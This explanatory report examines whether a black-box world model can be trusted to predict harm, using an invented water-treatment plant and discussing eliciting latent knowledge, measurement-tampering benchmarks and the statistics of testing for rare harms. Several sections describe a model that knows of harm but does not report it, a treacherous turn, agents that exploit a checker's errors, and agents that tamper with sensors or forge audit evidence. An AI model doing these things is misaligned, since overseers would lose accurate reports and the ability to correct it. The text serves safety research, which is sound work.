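# Whether a Black-Box World Model Can Be Trusted to Predict Harm

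## What a black-box world model is and why its predictions of harm are hard to trust

A world model predicts how the world will change, given its present state and an action. An operator or another machine can use it to test an action before taking it, and drop the action if the predicted outcome looks bad. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could compare alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea's later history in computer science. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU answered questions about a hand-coded world of toy blocks. Hand-coding did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models altogether. Neural networks revived them,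 because a network can learn an approximation of its surroundings through training, without a programmer having to write one.

The revival made world models harder to understand. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, its weights, and nobody can tell from them how it reaches a particular forecast. Such a model is called a black box because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between. It has very little interpretability, which is the degree to which people can explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers disagree about whether today's large networks contain anything like Craik's model. According to Quanta Magazine, current generative systems appear to learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that work in particular situations and may contradict one another.

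Someone who has to act on a forecast can set that dispute aside and ask only what reason there is to believe the model when it predicts that an action will do no harm.

### An invented water plant

A hypothetical plant takes in river water, doses it with chemicals and sends it to a town. All the numbers in this example are invented. Operators occasionally propose a change to the dosing, and a trained neural network predicts whether the change will push a certain contaminant over the legal limit within 24 hours.

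That yes-or-no quantity is the harm variable, H. It equals 1 if the contaminant goes over the limit in the 24 hours after the change and 0 if it does not. The network takes in the state of the plant, s, and the proposed change, a, and returns p(s, a), its estimate of the probability that H = 1. The operators have to define H before anyone tests the network. Otherwise they could decide after the event that a ten-minute breach at one tap did not count, which would improve the network's record without improving its predictions.

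Some of the facts that determine H are missing from the network's data. The contaminant might form when a dosing chemical reacts with organic matter in the river water, and the plant might send samples to a laboratory to measure organic matter only once a week. On the other six days, the amount of organic matter is a latent variable, meaning that it matters to the prediction but nobody observes it directly. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (Jacob Steinhardt, 2018) points out that a model can predict instrument readings well without correctly representing the latent variables behind them. Two networks can therefore fit the plant's log equally well even if only one of them tracks the organic matter.

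One desirable property of p(s, a) is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among the dosing changes to which a calibrated network assigns 10 percent, about one in ten leads to a breach. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the network can distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. For example, if one change in a hundred causes a breach, a network that assigns 1 percent to every change is perfectly calibrated.

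Stronger assurance would come from a learning-theoretic guarantee, a theorem that bounds a learned model's error, given stated assumptions about the data and the learner. A typical one has the form

Pr[ error(f) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where f is the trained model, error(f) is how often it will be wrong on new cases, and the outer probability is over the luck of which training examples came up. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the plant's engineers could be 95 percent confident that the network errs on at most 2 percent of new proposals. Note what this leaves open. With breaches at one in a hundred, a network that always answers "safe" errs on only 1 percent of cases. It meets the bound and misses every breach.

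The usual theorems also assume i.i.d. data, meaning examples that come independently from one unchanging distribution. The plant's log doesn't meet this assumption. Ten dosing changes in one dry August are closer to one observation than to ten, and the operators tried only changes they already thought sensible. A flood, a new supplier, or software that proposes doses no operator would have considered would each cause a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used.

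Even a small shift in conditions can make a model unreliable. Quanta Magazine describes how researchers at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1 percent of the streets at random, its performance dropped sharply. A system with a consistent internal street map could have rerouted. This model had apparently learned something else, and no one could have told that from its earlier accuracy.

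### The place of the world model in "guaranteed safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most developed proposal for relying on a world model's forecasts. "Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification, also mathematical, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

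At the water plant, the AI system might be a controller that sets the doses by itself. The specification could be that the probability of H = 1 stays under one in ten thousand on every day of operation. The verifier would try to prove that, according to the world model, no dose the controller can choose in any possible state of the plant violates the specification.

The phrase "relative to the world model" carries a great deal here. If the model is wrong about how organic matter reacts with the dosing chemical, the proof remains a valid proof and the town still gets contaminated water. The quality of the guarantee can be no better than the quality of the model, and so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of building one by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

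- Level 0: no explicit world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a learned model that generates probabilistic causal models, which are explicit accounts of what influences what and how strongly. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already written down.
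- Level 3: probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts in the field have audited in full.
- Level 4: models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no reliance on a particular world model, because the safety property holds in every possible world.

The water plant's network is at Level 1. A chemist could audit a Level 3 model of the same plant line by line and might notice that it had left out the organic matter, but the network has no such lines to audit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model should ideally be interpretable. It warns that a network can be confidently wrong in a novel situation, and that it is hard to extract what a black box "believes". The second problem also makes the specification hard to apply. If a simulator outputs only future sensor readings or camera images, nobody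 can check them against a rule about contaminants without first working out which outputs amount to contamination.

One reason to consider Level 1 anyway is that nothing better may be available. Skalse, who co-wrote the paper, has written that some uninterpretable components would probably be necessary to keep performance competitive, at least in some domains. An interpretable program for a given task might not exist, or might be too hard to find even with the help of powerful AI. This is despite his fairly relaxed standard for "interpretable". He would accept a large collection of rules of thumb if people could understand each rule, even without a theory of why it works, as with the advice to start a maze from the end. A model that doesn't meet even this standard might still be worth using, depending on what it is for.

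### The 2024 exchange

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned whether a Level 1 model could be of any use for predicting harm, in the comments under the forum post where Dalrymple and colleagues presented the paper. He thought that nearly all the interesting work in such schemes lay in finding out whether a predictive model "thinks" that harm will result. Skalse disagreed. He said that defining harm and building a world model are both hard, but that once someone has done both, it may not be very hard to detect whether a given action would cause harm.

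Greenblatt replied that he agreed people would be fine if they had access to all the important latent variables of a model that predicts as well as the AI it is checking, and could define harm in terms of those variables. He thought humans could judge by hand whether the values of most kinds of latent variable amounted to harm, so the main obstacle was getting the variables out of the model. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, named after the report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which a predictor shows what a security camera will see and people want to know what is really in the vault. Making the model interpretable is one possible approach, and there may be others, but in his words "this work still must be done".

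This report's question comes from Skalse's reply. He accepted the point for one way of building a world model. If engineers train a black box to predict raw sensor data and then try to extract the latent variables from it, they do have to solve that problem or something like it, and he was not optimistic that they could. But they could instead train a black box to directly predict the values of all the latent variables that their definition of harm requires. The result would not be interpretable, and he granted that "you may not trust it very much", unless perhaps it came with a learning-theoretic guarantee. But he said it would be easy to tell whether the model "thinks" that harm would occur.

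He is right on that last point, as the water plant example shows. The plant's network outputs a probability that H = 1. That probability is its estimate about the contaminant, so nobody needs to search the weights for a hidden one.

The proposal gives no reason to believe the model's output, and Greenblatt raised this problem by asking whether everything would now depend on how the model generalises. Anyone can train a network to detect whether a diamond is in a vault using examples that people can label. He thought the difficulty lay in the cases they cannot label, and in models that behave well until the stakes are high. Skalse then said he had been assuming that the latent variables are available during training, that people use the model only in situations that are in some sense within the range of the training data, and that the world model itself will not act against its users, although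 the AI whose actions it checks might.

These assumptions narrow the disagreement a good deal, and the plant comes close to meeting the first. Its operators can measure the contaminant for 24 hours after each dosing change, so they can label every past change. No such record exists for many of the harms people worry advanced AI could cause. There is no large set of labelled catastrophes to train on, and the most important forecasts, those of catastrophes, would be outside the training range of a model that learned from small accidents.

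The two also disagreed about how much a harm predictor has to model. Skalse argued that it only needs to predict the variables in the safety specification accurately, over the range of actions the AI might take. Engineers show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Greenblatt doubted that this makes the task much easier, because all kinds of intermediate events can affect those variables. For example, to predict whether code is dangerous, a model must be able to tell safe code from code that exploits an unknown security hole, which may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI that wrote the code has. He added that existing tools already handle bridges and protocols, and he wanted an example where a new world model would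 let people check something they cannot check today. Skalse suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a new chemical is harmful to swallow.

No such model existed, so the example is weak evidence. But the argument suggests that whether a black-box world model can be trusted to predict harm depends on the harm. Most of the world is irrelevant to a 24-hour forecast of one contaminant in a river, but the weather upstream or a farm emptying a tank into the river could still affect the result.

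### Four ways a forecast of "safe" can be wrong

Suppose the plant's network repeatedly gives a proposed dose a 0.1 percent chance of causing a breach, and each time the operators go ahead, a breach follows. One breach would prove little, since events with a 0.1 percent chance do happen, but repeated breaches suggest a fault. That fault could be of several kinds, and a check that catches one kind could easily miss the others.

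The simplest reason a black-box world model can mispredict harm is that the network lacks the information or has learned the wrong pattern. Skalse listed familiar examples: a network trained to distinguish types of tank that learned to tell night from day, an agent trained to collect coins that learned to go right, and a detector of criminality that learned to detect smiles. In each case, several patterns fitted the training data and the network put far too much weight on one of them. If every past breach at the plant came in hot weather, the network may have learned to rely on temperature and learned nothing about organic matter. It will then make confident but wrong predictions in a cold, muddy spring. The remedy is to test it under conditions where the two patterns predict different outcomes, since more data from the old conditions will fit both equally well.

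Greenblatt feared the case where "the model in some sense knows, but doesn't report this" more than he feared ignorance, which he expected to fade as models became capable enough to automate research. This case doesn't require deceit. Suppose the plant's contaminant sensor reads low whenever it is dirty, and the operators took their labels from the sensor. When dirt hides a dangerous level, a network that has learned both the chemistry and the sensor's error will correctly predict the label, which is "safe". Training on the harm variable directly does not help here, because the network learns to predict the record of harm. Tests that score forecasts against the same sensor will not find the fault either, so finding it requires a better measurement or an examination of the network's internals.

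Third, the model may behave differently in tests and in use. The extreme form is the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while its overseers can still correct it and badly afterwards. Skalse thought this unlikely in a world model unless its makers trained it on tasks that require pursuing goals, or trained it to model something that may itself be scheming, such as a human. He agreed that ruling it out would take a further property, either interpretability or a learning-theoretic guarantee. Greenblatt suspected that world models could not be kept distinct from agents in practice, since reasoning well about the world itself involves pursuing goals. A treacherous turn is far-fetched for a small network at a water plant, but the network may still behave differently in use if its test records are complete and live data have gaps, because it may respond to the gaps. If a model can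 distinguish test inputs from live ones, more tests of the same sort add little evidence. The evidence has to come from the model's weights or from inputs that it cannot distinguish from live ones.

The last kind of failure requires something outside the model that searches for its errors. Suppose the network's miss rate, the share of truly harmful actions that it calls safe, is one in a thousand, and a piece of software searches 100,000 candidate doses for the cheapest one that the network calls safe. If half of the candidates are harmful, about 50 harmful ones get through. If harmful doses also tend to be cheaper, because they skimp on treatment, the software will quite probably choose one of the 50, even if it is only looking for the lowest price. Skalse allowed for the same thing in an example about chess, where the AI under test might aim at the errors in the world model that checks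 it. A miss rate measured on doses that human operators used to propose is a poor guide to the miss rate on doses that a search has selected, so whoever tests the network has to search for its errors at least as hard as the software will.

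## Choosing what the model predicts and how harm is recorded

At the water plant, the harm variable H is 1 if the contaminant exceeds the legal limit within 24 hours and 0 if it doesn't. Even with this clear definition, the operators have to choose where in the plant to measure the contaminant, how often, and whether a single high reading is enough to count as a breach. If they sample every six hours, they will miss about two thirds of the breaches that last two hours and log each of those as H = 0.

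The time horizon also affects which harms are recorded. A new dose might loosen deposits in the pipes and raise the contaminant level on the third day. With a 24-hour horizon, the correct label for that change is "safe", so a network that predicts "safe" has made no error. A one-week horizon would include the delayed harm, but in a week the operators may change the dose five times and the river may flood, which would make it hard to tell what caused a breach.

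The operators also have to write down the situations in which they will consult the network, because Skalse's case for black-box prediction depends on staying within the training range. They should define these situations by things they can check on the day, such as the river's temperature, the size of the dose and the supplier. Organic matter would be a poor choice because they measure it only once a week.

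The tolerated error has to be specified as two numbers, a miss rate and a false alarm rate. If the plant considers 1,000 changes a year and 10 of them would cause a breach, a 10 percent miss rate lets one harmful change through each year, and a 10 percent false alarm rate blocks 99 harmless ones. The operators have to decide how many blocked harmless changes they would accept to prevent one breach, because data about the river can't determine that.

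### Predicting observations or predicting harm

Engineers can build the definition of harm into the system at either of two points. In the first design, the network predicts raw observations, such as the future readings of every sensor, and a separate rule then decides whether the predicted future is harmful. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, write the probability of harm in such a design as a sum over possible next states s′. Without their term for the agent's reward, which the plant doesn't need, it is

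P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(H = 1 | s′)

The probability of harm is the sum, over all possible states, of the network's forecast probability for each state times the probability that the rule counts that state as a breach. If the network gives a 2 percent chance of a state that is certainly a breach, and an 8 percent chance of a borderline state that the rule counts as a breach with probability 0.25, the probability of harm is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.04.

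With this design, the network can learn from all the plant's data, including unlabeled data, and if the legal limit drops, the operators can change the rule without retraining the network. But the rule uses only s′, so if s′ consists of sensor readings, the rule can respond only to what the sensors will show.

In the second design, which Skalse proposed, the network predicts H itself. There is no separate rule to apply, but every training example needs a label, and the plant must relabel the whole log whenever the legal limit changes. Relabelling is easy if the plant stored the concentrations, but impossible if it stored only "yes" and "no".

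### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), published by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in 2021, describes what can go wrong with the first design. In its example, a building full of sensors and actuators guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

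The search may select a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. People watching the predicted footage would still see a diamond. But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict what the camera would show afterwards.

The obvious remedy is to give the predictor a second output, a "reporter", which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only clumsily. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two different reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the room into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe and gives that as the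 answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers and have identical training loss on every case that people label correctly. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when a reporter is needed. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the training data better than the direct translator.

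Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider three ways of getting better labels, but none is sure to solve this. First, a person could operate the vault, invent tricks and label the results, because they would know about tricks that an observer might miss. But a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts would match all those labels and still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows. Second, AI assistants could teach the labellers that physics, but training might give the predictor knowledge more efficiently than any teaching could give it to people, so some facts would remain out of reach. Third, people could adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the footage, but that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case they could use it to label only footage.

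Each method lets people label more cases, but not all of them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu conclude that something besides data has to favour the direct translator. But they were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a strategy as soon as they could describe one plausible way for it to fail. They say it isn't obvious whether ordinary training would find the direct translator or a human simulator, and they don't claim that it usually finds the simulator.

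### Cases nobody can label

Skalse's design removes the reporter, because the network outputs only its forecast of H. Whether this also removes the problem depends on where the labels come from. Greenblatt thought ordinary training on human feedback would work just as well if the people giving feedback could see all the latent variables and high-stakes failures were not a concern.

Skalse had a good reason not to accept this. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play, so a position can be new to a chess-playing AI without being new, in the relevant sense, to a model of the rules. Human opponents would find only the weaknesses they happened to think of, whereas a verifier with an accurate model of the rules could check every line of play up to a given length. Similarly, the chemistry at the plant is the same whether an operator or software proposes the dose. A network could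 therefore predict the effects of doses no operator would suggest, but only if it had learned the chemistry rather than the operators' habits.

Greenblatt's reply to a related point, in the comments under the post by Dalrymple and colleagues, is harder to answer. He argued that when a model trains on easy, labelled cases and then fails on everything else, the failure can be called a generalisation problem, but at some point that term explains very little. His example was a model trained on fifth-grade maths problems that then has to tackle the Riemann hypothesis.

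*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a case closer to harm prediction. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to recognise either correct code or code that this engineer would call correct. Only code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice can show which it learned. The model predicts the label directly, with no reporter, but the ambiguity is the same as in the vault case. Direct prediction therefore removes the problem where people can label every relevant case, but elsewhere moves it to the cases they can't label.

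Friedl and colleagues also prove two theorems about this. In their set-up, an evaluator rewards the model for each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess, and an honest answer is the one the model itself treats as most probable. In the first theorem, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to anticipate. Every model that performs optimally under that feedback is then an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the training procedure does not favor any model over others that perform equally well on the training distributions.

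Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to predictors that are not agents, which would include the plant's network. The result is weaker than the word "impossibility" in the theorem's title suggests, because it rules out certainty but gives no probability of failure. It also does not rule out success for a procedure with some further basis for preferring the honest model, such as evidence from the model's internals. However, the developers' task may be harder in practice, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers share one list of variables, so that "diamond" means the same to both.

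The second theorem matters for the plant only if the evaluator would be wrong in some cases. The plant's evaluator is mostly a sensor, and a good laboratory can measure the contaminant after any dose, however unusual.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

There are two theories of what the entries in the plant's log mean. According to one theory, H = 1 when the contaminant has gone over the limit. According to another, H = 1 when the plant has recorded that it went over. Bengio and colleagues compare two such theories, which agree about everything else, in a short passage on the harm-recording mechanism. The comparison uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

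new odds = old odds × P(entry | "harm occurred") ÷ P(entry | "harm was recorded")

While the recording works, each entry in the log is equally probable under both theories. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. A learner that starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of "harm occurred" will still have odds of 3 to 1 after 500 entries or 50,000.

Suppose a film of dirt now forms on the plant's sensor. Each of the next ten dosing changes has a 30 percent chance of causing a breach, but only a 2 percent chance of causing one that the sensor registers. The log will most probably gain ten entries of H = 0. Each of those entries had a probability of 0.70 under "harm occurred" and 0.98 under "harm was recorded". The odds of "harm occurred" against "harm was recorded" therefore fall from 3 to 3 × (0.70 ÷ 0.98)^10, or about 0.10, which is nearly 10 to 1 in favour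 of "harm was recorded". The learner has reasoned correctly, since "harm was recorded" is a better account of the log. But when the operators ask about an eleventh change, they are likely to get an answer near 2 percent, although the true chance of a breach is 30 percent.

A second instrument can reverse this. If a laboratory tests the water after all ten changes and finds three breaches, and the operators correct the log, the odds favor "harm occurred" again and rise to about 960 to 1. Friedl and colleagues give a similar example in which a weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the developers score a capable model's answers against a different station, the model will stop repeating the jammed reading. The corrected log is still ambiguous, though, because the theory that H = 1 when the laboratory reports a breach fits it exactly as well as the theory that H = 1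 when harm occurs. Only a laboratory error would distinguish the two.

An agent that chooses the doses could bring about the same result that dirt causes by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe this by splitting the next state into a part that ordinarily determines the harm label and a remainder. Some rare values of the remainder make the label wrong, and an agent can try to reach them. At the plant, a dose that coats the sensor would make the label wrong, and software that searches for cheap doses with no recorded harm might find one.

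They suggest keeping both theories. Their method retains every theory whose posterior is high enough relative to its rivals and acts on the most pessimistic of them. With a low enough cut-off, the method will very probably retain "harm occurred" as long as the recording has not failed. If that theory also counts tampering with the record as a harm, the system can try to avoid the first tampering. The argument covers only the period before the first failure, so it doesn't apply to a sensor that has read low since it was installed.

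In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) also proposes rewriting the training data so that verified facts have one syntax and claims have another. At the plant, "the sensor read below the limit at 2 p.m." would be recorded as a fact about the sensor, but "the contaminant was below the limit" would be recorded as a fact only after an independent check. People could then question the model in the syntax for facts. Bengio says that this doesn't fully solve ELK, because the model's answers might leave out things it has learned, but he argues that with enough data and computing power its confident answers would be true. He also says he can't completely rule out that the meaning of the unobserved variables would drift.

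The plant should probably keep its log this way in any case, since doing so takes little effort and preserves the difference between a reading and a fact. The stronger claim is less certain, because "verified" is itself an entry that some process makes, and a model could learn to predict what that process would verify. Friedl and colleagues say their results cover Bengio's design, among others.

### Tests of tampering detection

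If a plant has several instruments, tampering with one will often make its readings disagree with those of the others. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such disagreements could help expose tampering that falsifies every instrument's reading at once. It introduced four text datasets, each with several yes-or-no measurements of one true outcome. In a trusted set of easy examples, the measurements always match the true outcome. In an untrusted set they may not, and the developers of a detector cannot see the true outcome. The hard examples are the "fake positives", where every measurement indicates success but the outcome was a failure.

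The first dataset represents the guarded diamond with short Python programs. A "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that initially contains a diamond, and three checks then test the list for shine, hardness and the name "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but a remaining rock of equal hardness passes the hardness check, and the protector has overwritten the other two checks. The second dataset contains stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and may forge the evidence that an auditor will examine. The third contains texts that may or may not meet a certain condition, and its measurements are indirect signs of that condition. The fourth contains functions that may pass all their tests and still be wrong.

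| Dataset | Training examples | Fake positives in training | Score for predicting single measurements | Detection without true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 25,000 in each of 8 variants | 10% of untrusted examples | 0.97 | four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | 3,825 | 13% of all examples | 0.92 | three beat them |
| Text conditions | 5,313 | 2% of all examples | 0.84 | two beat them |
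| Functions | 113,560 | 5% of untrusted examples | 0.77 | none beat them |

The scores in the table give the probability that the model ranks a random positive measurement above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Roger and colleagues scored the detectors similarly, by how often they ranked a real positive above a fake one. The technique that did best on the stories learns to use the model's internal activations to separate trusted examples, where no tampering happened, from examples where the measurements contradict one another, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering. The hope is that it will then recognise successful attempts. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well the techniques worked on the diamond data. In their results section, they report that none came close to a detector trained on the true labels, but in their discussion they say the techniques almost matched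 it.

These are early results on small models (350 million to 7 billion parameters), and Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves. Nothing in the experiment was trying to evade the detectors. A ranking score also doesn't give an operator a threshold for raising the alarm. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested many detectors on language models trained to have quirks. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought such methods might be useful in low-stakes applications but would need further advances before high-stakes use. The plant would get more from a second sensor and a regular laboratory test than from any of these detectors.

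### What blocked actions would have done

Even a perfect sensor cannot measure the effect of a dose that nobody gave. Once the operators start to follow the network's decisions, the log contains only the changes the network permitted. Suppose the operators consider 1,000 changes in a year. The network blocks 200 and permits 800, of which 8 cause a breach. The log would be the same whether the 200 blocked changes were all harmless or would all have caused a breach, but the network's error rates would be very different. If all 200 were harmless, its miss rate was 100 percent and its false alarm rate about 20 percent. If all 200 would have caused a breach, its miss rate was about 4 percent and its false alarm rate was zero.

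The errors that remain also tend to be changes the network wrongly blocks. When it wrongly permits a change, a breach follows, the log records it, and retraining can correct the fault. But a blocked change produces no outcome to record, so the log contains no evidence of the error. A network that wrongly treats cold water as dangerous, for example, will go on blocking changes in cold weather.

Bengio and colleagues accept some of this drawback because they aim to give safety guarantees without exploration that might do harm. In their experiment, an agent never samples an action that the safeguard rejects. It can still learn about rejected actions from the ones it takes, because the rewards of all ten available actions depend on the same hidden quantities. Chemistry might give a water plant some of this shared structure, but a model can use it only if it has the chemistry right. They list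 as an open problem that simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still class harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help, but this assumes that the mentor knows which actions are harmless.

The most direct remedy is to permit some of the blocked changes at random. The operators might pick 10 of the 200, dose a side stream that they can hold back from the town, and measure the result. If 3 of the 10 trials cause a breach, the best estimate is that 60 of the 200 changes would have caused one, so the miss rate is 8 in 68, or about 12 percent. With only ten trials, though, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 13 to 130 breaches. The method assumes that the operators choose the trials purely at random, that the side stream behaves like the main flow, and that the harm is mild enough to risk. The last assumption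 fails for severe harms, and trials of mild harms can substitute for trials of severe ones only if both kinds of harm arise in the same way.

The operators could avoid the risk by running the blocked doses through a chemical simulator. But its predictions are only as good as its model of the conditions the plant has avoided, which are the ones with the least data. The simulator is another world model, so someone needs grounds for trusting it too, though a chemist could at least audit one made of known equations.

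Records of past incidents contain real outcomes, sometimes of doses that nobody would now permit. The plant could use its own log from the years before the network, or the records of other plants, provided that the older conditions resemble the present ones and that people noticed and reported the incidents. The plant can use these records to show that a kind of dose can cause a breach, and to test whether the network would have flagged the recorded cases. But an archive of accidents omits the occasions when someone gave the same dose and nothing happened, so the plant cannot estimate the probability of a breach from it unless someone also recorded those occasions.

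## How many tests a rare harm requires

Suppose the water plant's operators have a correctly labeled log of past dosing changes. They can use the network to forecast the outcome of each change, then compare the forecasts with what happened. To learn from this, they need a suitable way to score the forecasts and enough cases. When the harm is rare, finding enough cases is usually harder than choosing a scoring method.

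### Scoring probability forecasts

A common choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For N forecasts it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − H)²

where p is the network's forecast for a change and H is the harm variable. Lower is better. A forecast of 10 percent adds 0.01 to the sum if there is no breach and 0.81 if there is one.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score. If the true probability of a breach is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better. The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p = q. The absolute difference between p and H doesn't have this property. If the operators used it as the score, the best forecast for any change with a risk below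 50 percent would be zero.

A good average score can still hide what the operators most need to know, so they should also make a calibration table, which groups the changes by forecast and shows how often a breach followed in each group. The table below does this for three invented networks and the same 10,000 changes, 100 of which caused a breach.

| Network | Forecast | Changes | Breaches | Observed frequency |
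|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| B | 0.25% | 9,600 | 24 | 0.25% |
| B | 19% | 400 | 76 | 19% |
| C | 0.25% | 9,600 | 24 | 0.25% |
| C | 50% | 400 | 76 | 19% |

Networks A and B are both perfectly calibrated. But if the operators block every change with a forecast above 10 percent, A flags nothing and its miss rate is 100 percent. B flags 400 changes, with a miss rate of 24 percent and a false alarm rate of 3.3 percent. C flags the same 400 changes, so it has the same two error rates as B, even though it greatly overstates their risk.

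The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0099 for A, 0.0086 for B and 0.0124 for C, so A, the useless network, ranks above C. The operators could correct C by reading its "50 percent" as 19 percent, but no such correction would help A.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. When a breach follows, the penalty is 0.98 for a forecast of 1 percent and 0.9998 for a forecast of one in 10,000. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the penalty for a breach is −ln(p), which is 4.6 for the first forecast and 9.2 for the second. The logarithmic score is therefore better for detecting a network that gives very low probabilities to harms that then occur. Whichever score the operators use, they also need the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the threshold where they will block changes.

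### What a run of tests without a miss shows

Suppose engineers test the network on n harmful changes and it misses none of them. If its true miss rate is r and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^n. With 95 percent confidence, the engineers can rule out every r for which that probability is below 0.05. The largest r they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

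Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. If a network catches all of 100 harmful changes, its miss rate is below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If it catches all of 1,000, the bound falls to about 0.3 percent. The confidence level means that a network with a miss rate of 3/n or more would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that r has a 95 percent probability of being below 3/n.

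Unlike a learning-theoretic guarantee, this bound doesn't depend on how the engineers trained the network. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent, they need to test 299 harmful changes with no miss, since ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1. To allow one miss, they need 473 harmful changes, and they have to choose that plan in advance. Otherwise they could extend every failed test, and a bad network would pass too often.

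Only harmful changes count towards the 299. If one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, the engineers would need a random sample of about 3 million proposals to include 299 harmful ones. The plant considers 1,000 proposals a year, so this would take about 3,000 years. The engineers would also have to observe the outcome of every harmful proposal, including those the network blocks. By contrast, they can show a false alarm rate below 1 percent with 299 harmless changes, which they could collect in four months.

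The engineers would need about the same number of proposals if they ignored the miss rate and instead counted breaches among the changes that the network approves. With one harmful proposal in 10,000 and a miss rate of 1 percent, about one approved change in a million causes a breach. By the 3/n rule, showing that the breach rate is that low takes 3 million approved changes without a breach.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the 299 harmful changes came in groups of ten, each from one spell of weather, and the network either catches every breach in a group or misses every one. The engineers then have only about 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

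### Harms too rare to test for

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. They would also need far more than one failure to estimate the failure rate well.

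Programmers usually fix the bugs they find, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these probabilities. If the trend continued, the program, running ten inputs per second, would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

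Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, but it does not cover the water plant. If a system receives only one input a day in use and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The plant's network receives only a few proposals a day, and a computer can run it in a fraction of a second. But they pointed out that testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, which at the plant means dosing the water and waiting 24 hours.

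Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. They asked what an observer with no prior belief about a program's reliability should think after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of such ignorance,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

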